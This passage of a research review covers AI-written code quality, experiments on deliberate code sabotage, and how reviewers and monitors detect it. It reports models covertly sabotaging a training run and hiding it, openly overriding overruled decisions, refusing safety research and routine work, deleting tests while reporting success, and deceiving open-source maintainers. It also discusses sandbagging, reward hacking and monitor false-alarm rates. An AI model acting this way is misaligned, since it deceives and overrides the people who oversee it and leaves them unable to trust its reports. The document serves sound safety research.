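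Neither experiment had people maintain the code. Patel and colleagues left this out because it would have taken too many developers. Code that the next agent can work with easily could still be slow for a human team to maintain, because a person may need an afternoon to read a long, repetitive file that an agent can read in seconds.

### The tests that agents write

Agents could write tests for behaviour in their code that nobody has checked yet. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests often miss the lines that agents change. They also found that 49.6% of the agents' pull requests that changed program code also changed tests. In those pull requests, the agents' test changes raised the average share of changed lines that the tests ran from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java projects and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python projects.

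A minority of pull requests produced all of that gain. In Python, only 22.5% of pull requests with test changes showed any improvement. Of the rest, about three quarters added new tests that didn't run the agent's new lines. New tests often don't run the changed code, though a reviewer who sees them may reasonably feel reassured.

Error handling was the least tested kind of code. In Python, 81% of the new lines in error-handling blocks were never run by any test. The Java figure was 86%, though from only 43 lines. Error handling was also where CodeThread's rewrites most clearly departed from the originals, which suggests that the gaps in testing and quality overlap.

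Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure human pull requests, so people may be just as careless. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from AI-written pull requests with 24,941 from human-written ones. The agents' tests tried about twice as many kinds of unusual input, such as zero, an empty list or a missing value, but people's tests were slightly more likely to check for a specific result (88.1% of checks, against 85.4%).

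The agents' files also had more signs of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Flaky tests are harmful because people learn to ignore their failures. Jhanglani and colleagues found an average of 0.41 warning signs per file for agents and 0.30 for people. But they mostly counted patterns in the text, such as opening a file or using a random number, and many tests do those things safely.

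### Speed and security

Even when AI agents are trying to write fast code, they can fall far short of experts. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a benchmark of 498 tasks in which the agent must speed up an existing program. On average, agents achieved less than 0.23 times the speedup that experts did. For example, if an expert made a program ten times faster, an agent at that level would make it less than 2.3 times faster.

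This shows how well agents optimise when asked to. A baseline for unrequested inefficiency would instead need to measure how often an agent working on another task writes a needlessly slow function, like the one that compares every pair of entries in a list.

Security figures depend heavily on which code is examined. The same review describes a benchmark built from 150 real vulnerabilities, where the strongest of six leading agents wrote working, secure code in only 25.1% of 450 tasks. Ordinary pull requests look much safer. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the program, in code that agents and people had added to public projects. At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of the AI-written pull requests and 4.6% of the human-written ones.

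Both results can be true. The benchmark has agents work on parts of code where programmers are known to have made dangerous mistakes, and most ordinary changes don't touch such code. It also counts code that doesn't work as a failure. Kraishan's search looks only for text patterns that match eight types of weakness, so it will miss flaws that depend on how several pieces of code interact and will flag some harmless lines.

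### What happened after the merge

Kraishan mainly studied what happened to agents' code in real projects. He followed changes from five products (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) for 90 days after the merge and compared them with human changes from projects that used both agents and human developers. The full dataset contains 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, including the AI-written ones that Duma and colleagues used to study code review.

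One sign of a bad change is that someone later reverts (removes) it. Kraishan found reverts for 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents had rates close to the human one. The agents therefore differed more from each other than they did, as a group, from people, so a single baseline for "AI-written code" would have been too high for Codex and too low for Devin.

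Another sign is churn, the amount of further editing that a change needs. For each pull request, Kraishan counted later edits to the file it had changed most, and divided that count by the size of the pull request. Claude Code did best by far on this measure, with a median of 0.5 edits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people. Much of this apparent advantage could come from the size of its pull requests, which had a median of 495 changed lines, against 52 for people. Two later edits to a 500-line change count as 0.4 per 100 lines, while the same two edits to a 50-line change count as 4.

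Suspicious security patterns appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, about twice the human rate. Its pull requests also had nearly ten times as many lines, so size may explain some of the difference.

These results are reassuring up to a point. They come from real projects, include a human comparison, and show no widespread problem with the quality of AI-written code. However, the tasks were not randomly assigned, and people may have given Codex the simple ones. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages that developers attached to later edits, a method that misses cases where a developer rewrote a bad function without saying so. Ninety days is also a short time for a design flaw to cause harm, and all five products now run on much newer models.

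### How many changes a fair comparison takes

Suppose a company is choosing between two coding agents and wants to know which one produces fewer design flaws. Its engineers review a random sample of changes from each and record whether each change has a flaw. A standard formula gives the number of changes, n, that they should review per agent:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

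Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' true flaw rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance.

If one agent has flaws in 20% of its changes and the other in 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4, so 79 changes per agent are enough. A small team could review those in a week or two. If the rates are 20% and 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 changes per agent. At 15 minutes a review, checking both agents' changes would take about 545 hours. The number rises steeply because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

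The last column below applies the same formula to Kraishan's results. It gives the approximate number of changes needed, from the agent and from people, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size from the human revert rate of 11.5%.

| Agent | Merged changes followed | Reverted | Changes needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 430 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 2,000 |
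| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 17,000 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 15,000 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | over 1 million |

Kraishan had about 3,000 human changes, which was plenty for a comparison with Codex and roughly enough for one with Devin. He correctly reports that he could not distinguish the other three agents from people, but this doesn't mean they were equally good. Claude Code had only 267 changes, so its true revert rate could have been several points above or below the human rate.

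A program can count reverts, but finding design flaws usually takes a skilled reader, and readers make mistakes. If reviewers notice 70% of the flawed changes and wrongly object to 10% of the sound ones, true flaw rates of 20% and 40% would appear as 22% and 34%, and the company would need 216 reviews per agent instead of 79. Errors or differences of taste on this scale seem realistic, since the maintainers in METR's study objected to a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

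A larger sample also can't correct for unequal work. If one agent gets the easy tasks, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong difference. The company can avoid this by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. This removes much of the variation in difficulty and usually reduces the number of reviews needed. Pan and colleagues paired their tasks this way, and with 1,996 pairs they could measure a 5.6-point difference to within about 1.6 points.

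## Have AI models been seen to degrade code deliberately?

Researchers have seen models damage code on purpose, sometimes secretly, in staged tests that gave the models a reason to object to their work. In ordinary use, researchers have mostly found agents that exaggerate what they have done, which is dishonest but isn't an attempt to make the code worse.

The clearest evidence of intent in these cases is the model's written reasoning or a later admission, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect why the model acted as it did.

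### Staged conflicts

In 2025 a researcher gave Claude Sonnet 4 short programming tasks and a reason to fail them. In one version, the instructions made serving American interests the model's main goal. In an email, the company's technology chief then replaced that goal with a global programme and stressed that the function had to pass every test. In the other version, an email announced that a new, globally focused AI would replace the model as soon as the model finished its task. The researcher used eight tasks, running each 100 times under each condition.

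The model often sabotaged the code with errors and needless delays, and sometimes labelled the damage as intentional in comments. Those comments show intent, but they would also have revealed the sabotage to anyone who read them. The functions still passed most of their tests, which the researcher attributes to how easy they were. This experiment comes closest to sabotage through a quality that tests don't check, because some of the damage only made the code slower. But the story was so blunt that the model may just have been playing the role it suggested.

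*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation. The model is the main research agent on a project at a fictional AI company, where the team is about to train away another model's capacity for introspection. In earlier messages, the agent has objected that the training would leave the other model unable to say that it withdraws consent. The project lead has overruled the objection and restricted what the agent can post, and the training run starts that night.

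One transcript shows clear intent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the team would restart the run if the model cancelled it openly, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It changed the run so that training finished normally but removed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked detailed questions, and conceded, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

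Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and had another AI classify the outcomes. An outcome counted as an open intervention if the model blocked or changed the run without permission but told the team.

| Model | Covert interventions | Open interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
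| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Models intervened openly in 88 of the 240 runs and covertly in 12. Kimi's one covert act was to make an unauthorised backup, which hardly counts as sabotage, so almost all the secret damage came from one model. Open intervention is still a problem for a team that has made its decision, but the team knows about it and can undo it.

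These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Gemini's true covert rate in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues also looked for a scenario that would produce striking failures, and refined it mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different scenario might have produced such failures in one of the other models, so they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

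Gemini 3.1 Pro also raised the possibility that it was in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether the suspicion affected how often it sabotaged the work.

Gemini's behavior fits targeted sabotage better than diffuse sandbagging. Gemini made one decisive change to one experiment, and the change was plainly wrong once someone asked about it. It also acted on a moral objection that the scenario had supplied. Neither this simulation nor the Sonnet 4 experiment tested whether a model would slightly lower the quality of its work across many tasks for a reason of its own.

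### A test with a less pointed story

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a wider set of scenarios and found no confirmed sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants inside an AI company. Every task involved changing or monitoring an AI model. Some had a purpose the assistant might dislike, such as reducing a model's drive for self-preservation, and others had a neutral purpose, such as improving a model's mathematics. The scenarios also varied in whether the assistant was working on its own replacement and whether a person was present.

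An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms. In most of them, the model had done something less than ideal but given a reasonable justification. Souly and colleagues think the model had probably misunderstood the scenario, although they can't completely rule out sabotage.

The models objected to some of the work, but did so openly. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused safety research, for example on the grounds that a model's self-preservation was worth protecting in some circumstances. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help with AISI's real research, once when asked only to format some text. This agrees with the results of Lynch and colleagues, who had partly tuned their scenario to Opus 4.5 but still found that it told the team in all 8 runs where it intervened.

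A careful saboteur might have passed the AISI test by recognising it. The models could barely tell AISI's simulation from logs of real use on everyday programming tasks, but they could usually pick out the sabotage scenarios because the stakes were unusually high. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so GPT-5's clean result is weaker evidence.

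AISI has since tested newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, and again found no unprompted sabotage, according to Clauday's unsigned summary, *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*.

### A tendency that training can strengthen

Learning to reward hack in programming tasks can lead to worse behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to reward hack with one that hadn't. The reward-hacking version scored higher on a test of oversight sabotage (undermining people's ability to supervise the model), while the other version's score fell.

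The higher score makes it somewhat more plausible that a model could have a hidden aim, which is the first premise of the sabotage argument. But the researchers used a model that other people had trained, for research purposes, to cheat. The score also doesn't establish that the model has a lasting aim, so intent can at most be inferred. The same study tested whether the model would deceive people about tools and invent impossible facts, which are closer to bluffing than to sabotage.

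### Code that gets worse with the topic

A model might write worse code for people or causes it disfavours even if nobody provokes it. The researcher who staged the conflicts for Claude Sonnet 4 also tested for this. The model chose between pairs of large American companies 50,000 times, which gave a ranking of 100 companies. Coca-Cola and Costco came near the top, and some oil and gas companies near the bottom. The researcher then asked for the same eight functions again, naming one of the companies in a copyright notice at the top of each file.

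The ranking had no detectable relationship with the quality of the code, so the experiment found no evidence of sabotage. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.03 for the share of tests passed, −0.01 for running time and 0.02 for memory use. The researcher points out that a copyright notice is a very weak provocation, and that the model may have chosen companies for other reasons, such as which would make a better investment. The experiment also did not measure the code's design or security.

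*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions with different trigger words, and ran each version five times, for 30,250 tests. About 19% of the programs written for neutral requests had vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

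The Tibet figure is much less striking than it looks on its own, because there were 121 versions to choose from. Each version had 250 tests, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, about 20 more than a rate of 19% would give. The count for a single version would usually vary by chance by about 6 either way, but among 121 versions, luck alone would be expected to put the worst one about 16 above the average. The better evidence is that CrowdStrike linked insecure code to several related topics, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, which would be a strange coincidence.

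Even if the effect is real, it doesn't prove that the model meant to harm anyone. DeepSeek-R1 may have learned to associate these topics with refusals or hostile text, and that association may have degraded what it wrote next. Unusual requests may also get worse answers in general. Part of the increase could come from the rest of the request, if industrial control code is harder than average to write securely. Intent could also explain CrowdStrike's rates, but it isn't the most likely explanation.

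### What agents do in real use

Simulations do not show how often agents misbehave outside scripted scenarios. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed about 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI agents. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. An AI judge checked them for "overselling", meaning false or misleading statements about the work, and "monitor evasion", meaning weakening checks or review without the user's permission.

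| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one session, a user asked an agent to update some tests. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. The agent acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning but then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. In other sessions, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests but then quietly disabled them.

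These agents knew they were misreporting or breaking a rule, so they had some intent to mislead, but the rates don't measure whether they intended to damage the software. Zhang counted a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, if there was evidence of malice, or if the consequences were serious, for example because unreviewed code went straight to users, so an agent that was merely overeager could meet the definition.

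The large gap between the two datasets is a reason not to treat 1.8% as the rate for coding agents in general. Transluce's staff may give agents different work or supervise them differently. Zhang also warns against comparing the models, because they handled different, non-random sets of sessions. The published rates cover only severe cases, so mild exaggeration could be much more common.

The most serious real incident happened in July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test with open internet access. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive its maintainers into approving it. A maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

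The model's deception was deliberate, but its purpose was to solve the test. The model attacked someone else's software rather than sabotaging work entrusted to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs, so this was not an isolated event.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if someone asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Such a convenient and badly supported belief does little to excuse the attacks. It also makes intent harder to judge, because a model's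 written reasoning can contain an innocent explanation that had little to do with why it acted.

### Making work look good

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offers an explanation for much of this that doesn't assume a hidden aim. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he argues that AI models are improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good. He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking.

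Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers score hard-to-check work in reinforcement learning. For example, a model might have to write a program with ten parts and a report on it, and the grader might have time to run a few tests and read the report, but not to study everything. If the model completes nine parts, reports that all ten are done, and the grader doesn't notice, that attempt scores higher than one that completes the same nine and reports that the tenth is missing. Training then strengthens whatever produced the higher-scoring attempt. After many such tasks, the model may have learned to leave parts out and not report it.

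Greenblatt thinks this behaviour comes mostly from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, helped along by motivated reasoning, and he doesn't consider it intentional sabotage. He still considers it misalignment and a serious problem, and he would see a human colleague who behaved this way as pathologically dishonest.

One of Greenblatt's examples shows how such habits can damage an unchecked quality. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran code that hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented the leftover functions as a benefit, "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

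The program now had two versions of most functions, one of them unused, and a maintainer could easily have edited the wrong one. That could have suited a saboteur, but the model had also avoided the difficult part of the job, which offers another explanation for what it did. It also promptly admitted what it had done, which would be odd if it were trying to do lasting damage.

Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have overtaken. He also uses agents unusually, giving them very hard tasks and leaving them unsupervised for long stretches. He expects much less of this behaviour when someone works closely with an agent on routine software, which is consistent with the low rates Zhang found. For several of his examples, he isn't sure how much to blame on misaligned habits and how much on lack of ability.

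He gives about a 70% chance that these particular problems will be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they will be almost gone, for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. Good software design is easier to judge than such work, but judging it often takes more than a quick look.

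### What would tell the explanations apart

An AI could write a badly designed function because it is sabotaging the code, because it is trying to appear successful, or because it lacks skill. Changing the circumstances should have different effects in each case.

| Change or question | Sabotage | Apparent-success-seeking | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same task a different purpose | Quality falls if the work threatens the model's aim | No change | No change |
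| Tell the model that an expert will examine the design | Quality rises | Quality rises | Little change |
| Ask directly what is wrong with the work | The model denies or minimises the flaw | The model usually admits it | The model often doesn't know |

Changing the task's purpose is the most useful of these tests, but it is easy to get wrong. Greenblatt expects apparent-success-seeking to do more harm in safety research too, so poor work there wouldn't be enough to show sabotage. The two tasks compared would have to be equally difficult and equally easy to check. For example, an agent could write the same data-processing program for a project that might expose misaligned models and for a project on rainfall.

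Such a test would need many programs to detect a subtle effect. If 10% of the rainfall programs and 12% of the others had a design flaw, researchers would need about 3,800 programs of each kind, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, as with CrowdStrike's results, because the words in the request might affect quality for reasons unrelated to the model's aims. Researchers could add a third version on a topic that is just as sensitive but poses no threat to the model. If quality fell there too, sabotage would be a less likely explanation.

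Telling an agent that an expert will review its code mainly helps separate inability from the other two explanations. If the agent then produces a good design, it was able to do so all along, but it may have held back out of malice or because it was seldom rewarded for good design.

Asking a model directly about a flaw in its code is of limited help in determining whether the flaw was sabotage. Opus 4.5 readily admitted that its conversion was unfinished, as apparent-success-seeking predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also confessed to covert sabotage when the questions became specific enough. If a model flatly denied a flaw that it had described in its own reasoning, that would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than a confession.

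Effort may be a better clue, because an agent that wants to look successful has a reason to skip work but usually no reason to do extra work that makes the result worse. In the simulation, Gemini took additional steps to make a working experiment fail. In the published examples from real coding sessions, agents instead deleted tests, left tasks half done and skipped reviews. It would be harder to blame laziness if an agent wrote a good version of something and then replaced it with a worse one for no apparent reason.

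If the overselling disappears, that will be good evidence that developers have dealt with the visible habit, but much weaker evidence that no model has a hidden aim. Developers have a commercial reason to remove the overselling, and they prefer training methods whose models behave well in use. Greenblatt points out that this selection could also favour a schemer, which would try to look as good as possible outside training.

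## What do human reviewers and AI monitors catch?

Code reviewers often object to poor design, but a design flaw rarely shows whether the author meant harm. People can miss even distinctive sabotage. In one study, 94% of developers paired with an agent that secretly added malicious code failed to notice it. AI reviewers are getting better at finding bugs but are still weak at judging design. There is much less evidence on whether anyone can recognise code that an agent has deliberately made mediocre.

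### Review among honest people

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 by groups of students. About 75% of the defects that reviewers found made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect what the program did, so running the program could not have exposed them. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two projects, reports almost the same split.

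Reviewers therefore do find problems that tests miss, but the 75% figure overstates how thorough they are. The programmers had tested their code before review, which removed some functional bugs and so raised the share of other findings. Many findings were also minor. At the company, roughly a third of the maintainability problems concerned documentation, such as names and comments, and about a tenth concerned layout. The other 55% concerned structure, such as a homemade version of a function that already existed. Structural problems can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment with two programs that did the same thing. People took 28% longer to add features to the program with the worse structure and 36% longer to fix its errors.

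The 75% is also a share of what reviewers found, so it is little help in estimating how much they missed. Suppose a change contains 100 design flaws and 10 bugs, and its reviewers find 9 of the flaws and 3 of the bugs. Design flaws make up 75% of their findings, even though the reviewers missed 91 of the 100.

A reviewer usually has to know a better approach to object to the one taken. The professionals found more design-level problems than the students, but their software was also much larger and more complex. They also had good conditions for finding such problems, since most of them worked on the same part of the code as the author, read the change in advance, and then typically discussed it for 30 to 90 minutes.

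Reviewers have less time for this when agents write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests and each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, and reverts did not become more common. But He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture maintainability, which is what reviewers in the 2009 study mostly commented on.

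Developers report being warier of AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% reported needing more evidence to approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If they still had doubts after reviewing it, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

Their behaviour looks less cautious. Duma and colleagues examined projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. Among the pull requests that got a review, people reviewed 25% of the human-written ones without AI help, but only 8% of the AI-written ones. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people, only 25% of whom said that they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have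 a subtle bug. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions.

### What AI reviewers find

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. An agent can consider a change alongside the whole file, its history and every test, and it applies the same scrutiny at any hour.

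AI reviewers are getting better at catching ordinary bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The reviewers were not told that there was anything to find. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge, so it often caught bugs that the original reviewers had let through.

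These results don't apply to qualities that tests cannot check. Yang and colleagues filtered out comments about style and restructuring, as well as work on performance, when they assembled the bugs. Among the remaining bugs, the AI reviewers did worse on those that didn't affect function and those that required knowledge of distant parts of the program. Their results also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where reviewers more often need to know the project.

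Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) set AI reviewers a harder test in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, using 90 AI-written changes that had all passed a benchmark's tests. Under stricter tests, 55 of them were wrong. The most accurate reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, still accepted 25 of those 55 (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). Some of the 25 acceptances may have been reasonable, because the stricter tests often demanded behaviour that the original request might not have required. Shen and colleagues told the reviewers to reject a change only if it had a significant functional defect or left a requirement unmet. Reviewers could comment on performance and complexity, but they were supposed to accept a slow or overly complex change if it worked.

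The most direct evidence on design comes from *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026). Zhou, Yu and colleagues used AI to analyse 600 review discussions about Linux memory management, and found that about 60% involved a choice between several workable designs. In one discussion, the programmer had to choose between two functions that wipe a block of memory. Both leave it blank, but one does more work per second and the other lets the computer respond sooner to other tasks.

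Zhou and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers would raise 79 such trade-offs that human reviewers had raised. They scored the AI reviewers by F1, which combines the share of the trade-offs that a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and the best existing one scored 0.213. A reviewer would score about that if it found a fifth of the trade-offs and a fifth of its reports were correct. Access to lessons from past discussions raised the score to 0.259. These scores may be somewhat too low, because a sensible point that no human had raised would count as wrong.

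AI and human reviewers also comment differently. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' opening comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change. These questions made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code and 17% on AI-written code. Asking why someone chose an approach is a good way to find out whether they had a good reason. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers, and the adopted AI suggestions increased code size and complexity more than the adopted human ones.

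An AI reviewer may also be the same agent that wrote the code. This was true in 94% of the conversations in Zhong and colleagues' data in which an AI reviewed AI-written code. An agent that doesn't know a faster method when it writes a function is unlikely to suggest one when it reviews that function. If the agent were misaligned, its reviews of its own code would not protect against sabotage.

### Working with a saboteur

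*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, is the largest test of whether people notice sabotage. More than 100 participants each spent about five hours on a programming project with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M2.7. The agent also had a hidden task that involved adding malicious code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage. Judging by the participants' feedback, the main reasons were that they barely reviewed the code, found the agent's cover story plausible and trusted it too much.

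In one version of the experiment, a monitor warned participants about the malicious code. The sabotage succeeded less often, but 56% of those participants still accepted the code. Because the monitor had already flagged the code, a more accurate one would not have helped them unless it also persuaded them to reject the change or blocked it automatically.

People may be less careful with a study exercise than with a product they are responsible for, so 94% is probably too pessimistic for a team that reviews its code closely, though it may be close for a team that mostly approves changes without comment.

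The experiment tested only malicious code, and warnings about poor design would probably change fewer decisions. A warning about malicious code can point to a particular harm, but a warning that a function is slower than it needs to be looks like an ordinary suggestion from an AI reviewer. Developers usually reject those suggestions, often for good reasons.

In a game from Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), a model tried to get serious bugs past an AI reviewer. It won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate test with people, many participants noticed that a model was giving them misleading advice, but others accepted it without question. In tests from *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, agents made meaningful progress at sabotaging machine-learning work and could deliberately hold their results to a chosen lower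 level. UK AISI's *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents* examines whether monitors catch a coding agent that researchers have told to act against its users.

### What a monitor has to go on

A monitor can read an agent's actions, written reasoning and finished code, all of which reveal more about a distinct harmful act than about poor quality spread throughout the code.

Some actions, such as deleting a test without permission or sending private data to an unknown address, stand out because honest work seldom involves them. But an agent that produces a clumsy design opens the same files and runs the same tests as one that produces a good design.

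An agent's written reasoning can reveal its intent directly, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in the simulated training run. But a saboteur may write a slow function without mentioning speed. An honest agent that never thought of a faster method wouldn't mention speed either, so the omission doesn't help a monitor tell the two apart.

The finished code contains the flaw, but some flaws are much stronger evidence of sabotage than others. A backdoor is strong evidence because there are few innocent reasons to build one. A copied definition or a slow loop is very weak evidence, even when the code is clearly poor, because both are common in honest work. It may not even be clear that the code is poor, since experienced maintainers often disagree about that.

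### When sabotage is rare

Even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if nearly all the work is honest. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes a year and 100 of them are sabotage. Its monitor flags 55% of the sabotaged changes and 6% of the honest ones, about the same rates at which Opus 5.5 rejected wrong and correct changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment. The share of flagged changes that are really sabotage is:

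share = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here p is the proportion of changes that are sabotage (0.001), s is the chance that the monitor flags a sabotaged change (0.55), and f is the chance that it flags an honest one (0.06). The share of flagged changes that are sabotage is 0.00055 / (0.00055 + 0.05994), or about 0.9%. Out of 100,000 changes, the monitor would flag 55 sabotaged ones and 5,994 honest ones. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take people about 1,500 hours.

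The table compares this monitor with a much more precise one and with one that detects needless inefficiency without error. It assumes that 10% of honest changes are needlessly inefficient, as are all 100 sabotaged changes in the last row.

| What the monitor looks for | Sabotaged changes flagged | Honest changes flagged | Share of flags that are sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, with 6% false alarms | 55 | 5,994 | 0.9% |
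| Malicious code, with 0.1% false alarms | 55 | 100 | 35% |
| Needless inefficiency, with no errors | 100 | 9,990 | 1.0% |

Better technology can move a company from the top row to the middle one, where checking every alarm takes about 39 hours a year. It can't improve the bottom row, because that monitor already identifies inefficient changes perfectly. The 9,990 honest changes it flags are inefficient too, and they count as false alarms only because the agent didn't intend sabotage. The company might still want to fix them all, but it would learn very little from them about whether its agent was misaligned.

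False alarms also wear down the people who receive them. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short hardware designs and found that the reviewers rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct work. It calls false rejection the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

Diffuse sandbagging would be more common than in this example, because one model might write most of the company's code and hold back throughout. In the earlier example, where sandbagging raised the rate of inefficient changes from 10% to 12%, one in six inefficient changes would be deliberate, but only a count over thousands of changes would reveal the increase.

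### Auditing the model

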